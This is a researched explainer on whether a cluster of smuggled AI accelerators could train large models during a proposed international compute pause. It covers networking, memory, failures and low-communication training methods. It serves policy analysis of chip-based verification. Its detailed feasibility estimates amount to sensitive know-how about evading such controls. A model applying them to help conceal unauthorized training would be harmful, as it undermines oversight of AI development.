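# Networking, memory, power and hardware failure in a training cluster built from smuggled chips

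## The question and the parts of a training cluster

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are groups of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, mostly Nvidia's data-center GPUs) connected fast enough to all work on one model at once. Several proposals for slowing or stopping AI development target this hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the usual reason, which is that chips are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. But some accelerators may stay out of inspectors' reach. Whether those could still train a large model depends on both the chips and the other equipment in the building.

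In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) that the world develop the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. He preferred legal liability for harm done with AI, and would turn to such a pause only if he became convinced of the need for what Bitcoinist quoted him as calling "something more 'muscular' than liability rules". He repeated the proposal in December 2025 in response to US senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. The AI researcher David Krueger has since argued for a more direct version in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (Krueger,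 2026), saying that stopping AI is possible but means targeting the chips.

In the more advanced form of Buterin's scheme, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would apply to every device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all of them, and a government would find it hard to exempt its own army. The scheme would not cover laptops and other consumer hardware. Buterin called the pause a stopgap because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. His range for the pause extends to two years, so a hidden stockpile would have to keep working that long to defeat its purpose.

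### Why hidden accelerators matter

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate was roughly 3% of the world's stock at the time, or three times what would have been left running after a 99% cut to that stock.

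These shares go out of date quickly, because the world's stock tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that some 60 very large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents and 27% of deployed computing. That implies a total of very roughly 44 million, since some of those sites were unfinished. The same 660,000 would be 1.5% of that total. A 99% cut would leave about 440,000 legal H100-equivalents, which is less than 660,000 but somewhat more than the low end of the smuggling estimate. A 90% cut would leave about 4.4 million, and the smuggled chips would equal about a seventh of that.

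These chips got past American export controls, but reselling them inside China is legal, and a Chinese government that had joined a future pause could presumably find many of them. The chips are also spread out. Epoch AI's sources include a vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time. So the national total matters less than how many chips a single holder could assemble and keep running.

If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers one answer to how big such a cluster would have to be. Its annotated draft treaty would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. The drafters think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical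 speed in 8-bit arithmetic would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the scale at which the treaty would prohibit training outright.

At the same pace, a thousand H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, about sixty times the prohibited amount, and the drafters are not sure anyone would detect a cluster of that size. They mention the risk that private citizens might build a cluster from "loose" chips, but they do not expect many chips to be missing once inspectors have cataloged the rest. The smuggling estimates suggest that this is a little optimistic. However, the calculation overstates what the cluster could do, because it assumes that the chips never break and never have to wait for data from the network.

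Buterin's weekly signatures would not close this gap soon, because accelerators already in use lack the required trusted chip. The treaty drafters expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and think retrofitting existing chips could take one to two years if authorities already knew where they were. For existing chips, a pause would therefore depend on finding them and on the practical difficulties facing whoever holds any chips that are not found.

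### What a cluster contains

Most of those difficulties concern parts other than the accelerator. A server with eight H100s shows what they are.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the model during training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it in the same package as the processor, so anyone who has the accelerator also has the memory. But a technician cannot replace a bad stack of HBM the way they would replace a memory stick in a desktop computer, and a serious fault means losing the whole accelerator.

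The eight accelerators are modules that plug into a baseboard, a large circuit board that also carries NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection between accelerators. For an H100, NVLink moves up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, and switch chips on the baseboard let any of the eight reach any other at that speed. Nvidia supplies the baseboards to server makers. No other manufacturer offers an established substitute, so the baseboard is perhaps the hardest part to do without.

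The baseboard sits inside a host server, which also has ordinary processors, system memory, local drives, power supplies and fans. The processors feed data to the accelerators and start their work. Network cards carry traffic out of the server. Servers for large-scale training usually have one card per accelerator, at 400 gigabits per second in the H100 generation. That is 50 gigabytes per second each way, a ninth of the NVLink figure, so even a well-equipped cluster moves data much more slowly between servers than inside them.

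The cards connect to switches, which forward traffic between servers, and larger clusters arrange their switches in two or three layers. Copper cables reach only a few meters at these speeds. Longer links use glass fiber, with a plug-in optical transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. A two-layer network that gives every accelerator its full speed needs two links per accelerator, and therefore up to four transceivers. An unauthorized buyer has more potential sources for switches and transceivers than for baseboards, because several manufacturers make them for ordinary data centers.

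A cluster also needs shared storage for the training data and the saved state of the model. It needs electricity, about 10 kilowatts for one eight-H100 server at full load, and cooling to remove the same amount of heat. Finally, the vendor gives a legitimate customer firmware updates, engineers who diagnose faults, and replacement parts under warranty.

### One training step

Following a single step of training makes it easier to see what each part contributes. Suppose a cluster has 125 servers with eight H100s each, a thousand accelerators in all, and the model is small enough for each server to hold a complete copy.

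Every server reads a different batch of text from storage. Its accelerators run the text through the model, compare the model's predictions with the actual next words, and work backward through the layers to compute gradients. The gradients show in which direction and by how much to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the error.

Eight accelerators share this work because the model is too big for the memory of one. The software splits each layer into eight pieces, one per accelerator, and the accelerators must combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. The usual method requires about four of these exchanges per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 80 layers needs more than 300 inside the server for one batch. NVLink carries all of them, and the accelerators can do little while they wait.

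At the end of the backward pass the 125 servers hold 125 different sets of gradients. The copies of the model must not drift apart, so the servers combine the sets over the network in an operation called all-reduce. If *gᵢ* is the set from server *i*, every server ends up with the same average:

*g* = (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *g₁₂₅*) / 125

Each copy then applies the same update, and the next step begins. This exchange happens only once per step, but it includes a number for every parameter in the model, which can total tens or hundreds of gigabytes. Software can start sending gradients from the last layers while the accelerators are still working on the earlier ones, which reduces the delay.

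Without NVLink, hundreds of small exchanges per step become slow, and each one delays the next computation. A poor network between servers slows one large exchange, which leaves more room for workarounds such as larger batches, compressed gradients and less frequent synchronization. A reasonable guess is that cheap switches hurt a cluster less than missing baseboards do.

No server can begin the next step until the all-reduce is complete. The other servers therefore have to wait for the slowest one, and in an ordinary run one dead server stops the other 124. At intervals, the cluster writes a checkpoint to storage, which is a copy of the training state from which a stopped run can resume. If the interval is an hour, a crash loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time the operators need to find the fault and restart.

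### Forms in which the hardware arrives

What a holder still has to find depends on how the accelerators were packaged when they went missing.

| Form | Included | Still to be found |
|---|---|---|
| Single modules or cards | Accelerator and HBM | Baseboards (for modules), host servers, network cards, switches, optics, storage, power, cooling |
| Eight-GPU servers | Accelerators, baseboard, NVLink, host processors, fans, power supplies, usually network cards | Switches, optics, storage, building power and cooling |
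| 72-GPU racks | Accelerators, host processors, NVLink across the whole rack, usually network cards, power shelves | Liquid-cooling supply, about 120 kilowatts per rack, storage, and switches and optics between racks |

The difference between a module and a card matters because they need different hardware. A card fits a standard slot in an ordinary server, so its holder can use it with parts sold on the general market. But cards are weakly connected, since NVLink bridges join H100 cards only in pairs and other traffic takes slower paths. A module is faster when mounted on a baseboard of its own generation, but it is close to useless without one.

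Whole servers avoid this problem, and they seem to make up much of the known traffic. Epoch AI tabulated alleged diversions of about 157,000 accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Roughly 80,000 of those come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. But if even half of them are accurate, many smuggled chips arrived in whole servers rather than as bare chips, and their holders already have the parts that would be hardest to replace.

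The complete rack is the newest form. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 each connect 72 accelerators through NVLink, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives them as examples of the most common server configurations, alongside the eight-GPU DGX H100. A complete rack arrives with the fewest missing parts, and much of the traffic in a training step stays inside it. It is also the least flexible of the three forms, because it needs liquid cooling and many of its internal parts fit only another rack of the same design.

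Newer chips also complicate detection. Epoch AI's conversions imply that each B200, the accelerator that followed the H100 generation, is worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A server with eight B200s therefore has about 20 H100-equivalents, already over the draft treaty's limit, and a rack of 72 comparable chips has about 180.

Packaging also affects how a stockpile ages. When a baseboard fails, it can leave up to eight working accelerators unusable. The holder of many identical servers can pool parts, moving working ones out of broken servers to keep others running. Someone who bought a few hundred accelerators in mixed lots from a dozen resellers can do much less of this, even with the same total computing capacity.

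### Interruptions and permanent failures

An interruption is an event that stops a training run. A permanent failure is a fault that a reset or reboot does not clear, so someone has to repair or replace the part. Many interruptions involve no permanent failure, such as a software crash, a network link that drops for a few seconds, or a memory error that disappears after a reset. Some permanent failures also leave the run unaffected. For example, a server with spare fans can keep working after one fan dies.

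Writers on the subject often confuse interruptions with permanent failures, and the error can be large. In an invented example, a cluster of a thousand accelerators has 100 interruptions in a year, and ten accelerators never work again. The permanent loss is 1% a year, or 2% over two years. Someone who counted every interruption as a lost accelerator would get 10% a year and 19% over two. The distinction matters for a cluster with no resupply because an interruption only delays work, while a permanently failed accelerator can't be replaced.

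Mean time between failures (MTBF), the average running time between one failure and the next, invites a related mistake. It can describe one part or a whole cluster. If *N* identical parts fail independently and at a constant rate, then

MTBF of the cluster = MTBF of one part / *N*

If each part fails on average once in fifty years, a cluster with ten thousand of them will have a failure about every 44 hours. Failures this frequent don't necessarily mean the hardware is poor, since 98% of the parts would still survive a full year.

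Replacement records from ordinary data centers are also an uncertain guide to how much hardware a smuggled cluster would lose. An operator under warranty has good reason to replace an accelerator that merely looks suspicious, whereas a holder without resupply would probably keep using it, so in that respect the records overstate the loss. But the ordinary operator can also send a faulty server back to its manufacturer, and without that option some repairable faults become permanent. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

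### Two positions

One view is that a training cluster built from smuggled chips is unworkable without the vendor's support. Nvidia, which supports only hardware sold through authorized channels, has said roughly this in public. The argument is that a cluster has many thousands of tightly coupled parts, some available from only one company, and that faults will occur faster than an unsupported team can diagnose and repair them.

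The opposing view is that such clusters work with an acceptable loss of performance. It holds that most of the missing parts have substitutes, software can make up for a slow network, and permanent failures are rare enough for a stockpile to supply its own spares. Harack and colleagues assume something similar about networking, that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. They chose this pessimistic assumption so that their verification plans will hold up even if it is true, so their use of it should not count as evidence for it.

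What is an acceptable loss? A crude model helps. Write the useful work from a stockpile as

*W* = *W₀* × *a* × *e* × *v*

where *W₀* is the work that the original accelerators would do in two years without faults or delays, *a* is the average share of them still in service, *e* is the effective training time (the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress), and *v* is the speed of the cluster relative to one with a proper network. Put in 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, purely as placeholders, and about a third of the work remains. The thousand H100s would then perform some 2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 6 × 10²⁵, which is still twenty times the amount that the draft treaty would prohibit. They would have to lose more than 98% of their potential output to fall below that line. A hundred H100s would have to lose about 84%.

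Gradual losses alone are unlikely to reach 98%, so the cluster is probably workable unless at least one of the three factors falls to near zero. For example, *a* is close to zero from the first day if the modules have no baseboards. If faults come faster than the operators can restart the run and save a new checkpoint, *e* falls to zero no matter how many accelerators still work.

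## How much memory and bandwidth a training run needs

How much a poor network slows a cluster depends on what data the accelerators have to send each other. That depends on how the software divides the model among them, and the memory on each accelerator determines how many pieces the software must divide it into.

### Memory

A finished model takes two bytes per parameter if it stores its parameters as 16-bit numbers. Training the same model takes about eight times as much. Most large runs use mixed precision, in which the accelerators do the bulk of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keep some quantities in 32-bit. Most also use an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. The usual count of bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced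 a popular way of saving memory:

16 = 2 (parameters) + 2 (gradients) + 4 (a 32-bit master copy of the parameters) + 8 (Adam's two averages)

The master copy is necessary because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. If *N* accelerators share the state of a model with *P* parameters evenly, the memory in bytes that each one needs is

*M* = 16*P* / *N* + *A*

where *A* is the space for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass leaves behind for the backward pass. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore needs 6.4 terabytes before activations, which is the entire memory of 80 H100s, or ten servers. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, gets 1,120 gigabytes from the same count, or 14 H100s.

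Activation memory is harder to estimate because it grows with the length and number of texts the model processes at once. For Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters, NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts activations at about 5.6 terabytes and total memory at 12.9 terabytes, which would fill about 160 H100s. NVIDIA's total allows four bytes for each gradient instead of two. Software can reduce activation memory by discarding many activations and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. According to NVIDIA, this adds about a third more computing if the software recomputes whole layers, and under 5% if it recomputes only results that take up a lot of memory but need little computing.

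Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them can save a lot of memory. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) gives formulas for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. For four of its layers and one text of 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words), the intermediate results take up about 25 gigabytes per accelerator if the software keeps them all and 0.25 gigabytes if it recomputes them all. The practical saving is smaller because most of the 25 gigabytes is attention scores, which current software usually avoids storing. Zhang and Su also allow 5 to 30% for memory lost in gaps between stored blocks. With that loss included, more than 100 H100s is a more realistic minimum than 80 for the 400-billion-parameter model.

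Memory is tight for a hidden cluster of two servers, but a cluster of a thousand accelerators has plenty. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the 10²⁴ operations that 16 H100s could perform in two years would suit a model of about 90 billion parameters, whose training state takes 1.5 terabytes, slightly more than the 1.3 terabytes of memory on the 16 accelerators. A thousand H100s could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time, which would suit a model of about 700 billion parameters. Its training state would take 11 of their 80 terabytes.

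### Newer number formats and mixture-of-experts models

Training in 8-bit numbers generally reduces the memory requirement by much less than half. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an 8-bit format called FP8, which no earlier open-source large model had used for training, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). In the company's tests on smaller models, the loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. But the company kept the master copy of the parameters and the gradients in 32-bit numbers and reduced only Adam's averages to 16-bit, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For a similar setup with 16-bit working parameters, Zhang and Su count 14 bytes per parameter, an eighth less than the usual 16. At that size, the 400-billion-parameter model would still fill 70 H100s. FP8 mainly helps with speed, since it doubles the theoretical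 rate of computing, though it also somewhat reduces the memory needed for activations.

Mixture-of-experts designs have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. These models replace part of each layer with many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so it needs about as much computing per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters. But it has to keep all 671 billion in memory, along with their gradients and optimizer state, which takes 9.4 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter. NVIDIA calculates that training the model on 256 accelerators would take 199.5 gigabytes of memory on each, unless the software recomputes activations or moves data elsewhere. An H100 has 80 gigabytes.

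Memory limits would most affect groups with few chips. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters for which the Adam optimizer's averages alone take about 800 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. To save memory, the developers froze a compressed copy of the experts and trained about 2.3 billion added parameters, which is a more limited form of training.

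A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the training state of a dense model with 96 billion parameters. Software can also move optimizer state to the server's ordinary memory between updates. NVIDIA reports that this frees 15 to 20 gigabytes per accelerator and adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step, though on machines with an unusually fast link between accelerator memory and server memory.

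### Four ways to divide the work

Developers divide training in four main ways, usually in combination, and the amount of traffic differs greatly between them. One example is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, in 60 layers with a width of about 6,500 (how many numbers represent each token between layers). Its training state takes 480 gigabytes, so an eight-H100 server can hold one complete copy with 20 gigabytes per accelerator left for activations. A cluster of 1,024 H100s has 128 servers, so it can hold 128 copies. If each training step uses 4 million tokens, each server handles about 31,000 of them.

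**Data parallelism** is the name for running several copies on different text, with one all-reduce per step. The usual all-reduce has two rounds. In one, the servers pass partial sums around until each server has the finished total for one slice of the gradients. In the other, they pass the finished slices around until everyone has all of them. Each round moves nearly the whole set, so with *n* servers and gradients of size *G*, each server sends

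2*G*(*n* − 1) / *n*

The example model's gradients take 60 gigabytes, so each server sends about 120 gigabytes per step, or 15 gigabytes per accelerator. This amount doesn't depend on how many tokens the step uses.

A variant called sharding gives each accelerator only a slice of the model's state and has it fetch the missing parameters from the others just before using them. In Mehta's calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators, sharding cuts the memory for each from 1,120 gigabytes to 140 and raises the traffic by half. That extra traffic can slow training even on excellent equipment. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes developers training a model called Solar Open on a cluster of B200 servers with 3.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth each. Their throughput fell by 22% when they went from 16 servers to 60 with this kind of sharding, and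 they had to rearrange the sharding to recover the loss.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer between accelerators, such as the eight in a server. Each layer requires four exchanges of partial results, so the example model needs 240 exchanges for every batch of text. For these exchanges, each accelerator sends about 170 gigabytes over a full step, eleven times its share of the gradient traffic.

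NVLink moves that much data in about 0.4 seconds. The slot in an ordinary server, at about 64 gigabytes per second, would take 2.7 seconds, and a 400-gigabit network card would take 3.4. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) gives delays of this kind as the reason developers normally keep tensor parallelism inside a group of accelerators joined by NVLink or something similar. If two sites were far enough apart to have a 20-millisecond delay between them, the 240 exchanges would add about five seconds per step, however fast the line was.

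Having an NVLink group at all matters much more than how big it is. Arfeen and colleagues compared group sizes for a model with 480 billion parameters. On 8,000 accelerators, group size made little difference. On 32,000, groups of 32 reached 87% of the best throughput per accelerator, and groups of eight reached 68%. A hidden cluster of a few thousand accelerators would therefore lose little throughput by using eight-GPU servers instead of 72-GPU racks.

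**Pipeline parallelism** gives successive layers to different accelerators, like stations on an assembly line. Only the activations at each boundary have to travel, which in the example is 0.4 gigabytes forward and the same amount back. Even a 100-gigabit link carries 0.4 gigabytes in 0.03 seconds. The cost is idle time while the line fills and empties. With *s* stages and *m* batches passing through, the idle share under a simple schedule is

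(*s* − 1) / (*s* − 1 + *m*)

With eight pipeline stages, chips are idle 47% of the time if each batch is split into eight micro-batches, and 18% if it is split into 32. Better schedules can remove most of this idle time, but they usually need more memory.

**Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. Each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to the accelerators that hold its experts and then bring the results back. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 of these layers, so a forward pass involves 116 exchanges. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 accelerators in eight servers, which put much of this traffic on the network between servers. In NVIDIA's measurements on H100s, the standard routine for sending the tokens out took 1.3 milliseconds among eight accelerators in one server and 9.2 milliseconds among 64. In a GB200 rack, where NVLink connects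 all the accelerators, it took 0.7 milliseconds among eight and 0.9 milliseconds among 64.

DeepSeek trained V3 with 16 pipeline stages and expert parallelism, but without tensor parallelism. So a large training run does not strictly need tensor parallelism, which depends on NVLink. Without it, someone with loose cards would still face more idle time or extra traffic. This suggests that a lack of baseboards is a serious handicap for someone who has cards, but makes training impossible only for someone who has modules.

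### How long one step takes

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step of the example therefore takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. In a well-run cluster, an H100 typically achieves about 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, or 400 trillion operations per second. This rate already allows for the time that tensor parallelism takes. At this rate, 1,024 H100s finish the step's computation in about 1.8 seconds.

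The table shows how long the all-reduce of 120 gigabytes per server takes at various network speeds, and how fast the cluster runs as a result. A speed of 100% means that the cluster never waits for the network. The third column assumes that the all-reduce begins only when the computing is finished, and the last assumes that it can overlap with the whole backward pass.

| Network per server | All-reduce | Relative speed, no overlap | Relative speed, best overlap |
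|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 0.3 seconds | 86% | 100% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 1.2 seconds | 60% | 99% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 10 seconds | 16% | 17% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 95 seconds | 2% | 2% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 minutes | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A training server normally has eight 400-gigabit network cards, which together provide 3.2 terabits per second. With a single 100-gigabit connection, which is good for an ordinary data center, the cluster would be idle five-sixths of the time. At 1 gigabit per second, roughly the speed of a fast home internet connection, 1,024 H100s would do about as much work as two. Runs that exchange gradients as 32-bit numbers would have to send twice as much data.

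### When the network doesn't matter

Servers can send gradients during the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 1.2 seconds. In the best case, the whole all-reduce fits within the backward pass. This requires about 800 gigabits per second per server, a quarter of the usual bandwidth.

However, this is optimistic, because a server may not have enough memory to process its 31,000 tokens at once. It then has to split them into smaller batches and add up the gradients, which are complete only during the last batch's backward pass. With four batches, the window for exchanging gradients shrinks to 0.3 seconds, so the server needs the usual network's full 3.2 terabits per second.

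Overlapping communication with computing can at most double the speed, because a step still takes at least as long as the slower of the two. DeepSeek came close to this limit. Its expert traffic took about as long as computing, and the two ran almost entirely at the same time, though this required reserving 20 of each accelerator's 132 processing units for communication. NVIDIA reports that expert traffic for the same model on H100s took 40 to 60% of training time before optimization, 30 to 40% with faster routines, and under 5% once it overlapped with computing. Both results depend on about 50 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth for every accelerator. On a network a tenth as fast, the traffic would take roughly ten times as long as the computing, and no schedule could fit it within the computing time. Large mixture-of-experts models are therefore poorly suited to improvised networks.

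For a dense model with one copy per server, the balance reduces to a simple ratio. If *C* is the speed of the whole cluster in operations per second, *b* the number of tokens per step and *B* the bandwidth of each server in bytes per second, then

all-reduce time / computing time ≈ 2*C* / (3*bB*)

Model size doesn't change the ratio of computing time to all-reduce time, because a bigger model increases both in proportion. A smaller cluster or a larger batch improves the ratio. With 128 H100s instead of 1,024, computing takes 14 seconds and the all-reduce at 100 gigabits per second takes nine. Even if the two don't overlap, that cluster runs at about 60% of full speed, against 16% for the larger one. A holder with a few hundred accelerators can therefore use a much slower network than a large company needs.

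Larger batches could help as much. The figure of 4 million tokens is conservative for a big run, since DeepSeek-V3 worked up to about 63 million. At that size the original example would run at about 74% of full speed over 100-gigabit connections, again with no overlap. But larger batches eventually stop paying off. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a standard approximation in which the improvement from one step is

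Δ*L* = Δ*L*ₘₐₓ / (1 + *b*ₙ / *b*)

Here *b*ₙ is a noise scale, which grows as the model improves. When the batch reaches that size, a step achieves half the greatest possible improvement, and enlarging the batch further mostly wastes computing. Published estimates disagree about how fast the scale grows, so it is hard to say whether a 30-billion-parameter model could use 63 million tokens per step efficiently.

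### Limits for very large runs

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can get before data movement limits it. They modeled a simplified network of stacked layers, calculated the traffic for all four kinds of parallelism, and searched for the arrangement that finishes a run of a given size within three months. In their model, H100 servers with standard networking begin to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times more than the largest run at the time. At about 2 × 10³¹ operations, no number of accelerators can finish the run within three months, because layers and training steps must run in sequence and each operation has a minimum delay of a few microseconds.

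A hidden cluster with a proper network would stay far below these limits, but the margin shrinks quickly with a worse network. In the simplified formula, the number of operations at which efficiency falls varies with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of the time available. Cutting bandwidth to a quarter lowers that point by a factor of 256, to about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Training for two years instead of three months then raises it by a factor of 64. A thousand H100s could perform at most 6 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, which is well below that point and agrees with the worked example.

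The formula shouldn't be extended much further than that, because it describes very large clusters and doesn't make sense for small ones. At 100 gigabits per second, for example, it gives about 2 × 10²² operations in three months, which one server could do without a network. The model also assumes that accelerators never fail.

All these calculations also assume that the servers combine their gradients at every step. Low-communication methods let each server, or each group of servers, take many steps alone before synchronizing. If they synchronized every 500 steps, the 16 minutes of communication at 1 gigabit per second would average about two seconds per step, roughly as long as the computing takes. The servers' copies of the model would diverge between synchronizations, and only training experiments can show how much worse the resulting model would be.

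## Training experiments on slow or improvised networks

Several groups have trained models without the network a large AI company would normally buy. Some used cheaper equipment in a single building. Others used standard servers but had them exchange data much less often, in some cases over the internet.

### A cluster of ordinary cards

In 2021 DeepSeek built Fire-Flyer 2, one of the largest clusters of the cheaper kind. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, installed as PCIe cards rather than baseboard modules. Each server had eight A100s and a single 200-gigabit network card. Nvidia's reference server at the time, the DGX-A100, had nine network cards and NVLink between all eight accelerators. Fire-Flyer 2 had no NVLink at first because DeepSeek expected to train mostly small models. The company added NVLink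 bridges between pairs of cards when language models became important.

DeepSeek divided the servers into two zones of about 600 each, gave each zone its own two-layer network, and joined the zones with a few links. The whole cluster needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a DGX-A100 cluster of the same size, and cost about half as much.

DeepSeek puts the cluster's performance at about 80% of the DGX-A100's. That figure is based mainly on a matrix multiplication benchmark for each accelerator, on which the cards reached 83%. It mostly reflects a slower card, so it is a weak test of the network.

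DeepSeek trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 8.4 million tokens per step. Going from 64 cards to 512 cut the time per step from 64.1 seconds to 9.7, so each card kept 82% of its speed. An and colleagues give 91%, but this doesn't match their step times. At 512 cards, each card did about 130 trillion operations per second, or 42% of an A100's theoretical speed, which is about the same as in a well-run cluster with full NVLink.

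The large batch helped, and so did pipeline parallelism, which split the model into four stages. If all eight cards in a server held the same stage, the server had to exchange only about 6.5 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes about a second at the speeds DeepSeek measured.

On DeepSeek's cluster, Nvidia's standard communication library reached only 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second between servers. DeepSeek had to consult engineers at AMD and Nvidia to trace the problem to a limitation of the AMD processors in the host servers. It then wrote its own all-reduce, which adds up the gradients in the server's ordinary memory, and reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second, or more than 10 with the NVLink bridges. Several dozen in-house developers worked on the cluster's software. Someone with smuggled chips could not easily ask Nvidia for this kind of help, though DeepSeek has since published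 the answer to this particular problem.

It is also unclear how far the design scales. DeepSeek reports language-model training on up to 640 cards and a communication test on 1,440, but no single run on all 10,000. When it trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, each card ran at 93% of its 40-card speed on 320 cards and 76% on 640. DeepSeek intended its next design for such models and planned to give each accelerator its own network card, as in Nvidia's own servers. This fits the earlier calculation that mixture-of-experts models are poorly suited to improvised networks.

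DeepSeek's V3 model is a more famous example of training on restricted hardware, but it is weaker evidence about cheap networks. The company used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the H800's NVLink moves 400 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, down from 900 on the H100. DeepSeek therefore trained without tensor parallelism and relied on the usual eight 400-gigabit network cards per server to compensate. This shows that a large run can work with less than half the usual NVLink bandwidth, at least if the network between servers is excellent.

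### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training changes the algorithm instead of the equipment. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Accelerators within a group, such as a single server or a whole data center, need fast connections to each other, but the connections between groups can be slow.

Each group holds a complete copy of the model, and all *M* copies start from the same parameters *θ*. Every copy takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without sending anything to the other groups. By then the copies have drifted apart. For each copy *m*, the software subtracts the new parameters from the old ones to get Δ*ₘ* = *θ* − *θₘ*, and the groups average these differences over the network:

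Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₘ*) / *M*, with the sum running over all *M* copies

The software then updates *θ* using Δ as if it were a gradient. This outer update has momentum, meaning it also includes a fading share of earlier updates. Every copy starts again from the new *θ*.

Each of these exchanges is about as large as an ordinary all-reduce, so synchronizing every 30 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of 30. Because Δ is not generally the gradient of any function, there is little theory to guarantee that the result will be a good model, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

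### Model quality and the number of copies

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports a systematic comparison run at Google. The team trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, tuned each method separately, and synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss relative to ordinary data parallelism, so negative numbers are improvements.

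| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

A single copy has no other copies to exchange data with, so the small improvement comes entirely from the outer momentum. Adding copies makes the result worse, but less so for larger models.

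Because loss falls slowly as computing increases, even a 1.1% increase in loss matters. Interpolating between the results for ordinary training at 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters suggests that using eight copies raises loss as much as cutting the computing by about a fifth. Using four copies is equivalent to a cut of around 5%.

Charles and colleagues used the trend to predict results for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, then trained both. Training with two copies did better than ordinary training, as predicted. They measured only quality and calculated the training times for slow networks.

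DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so training stalls unless the connection is fast at that moment. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) addressed this by synchronizing a few layers at a time, letting the copies of the model keep training while the data traveled, and rounding each number they sent to four bits. In their simulation, which ignored traffic inside each site, accelerators could spend 95% of their time computing with 1 to 5 gigabits per second between sites, for models of up to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The largest model they actually trained had 4 billion parameters, and they used two copies.

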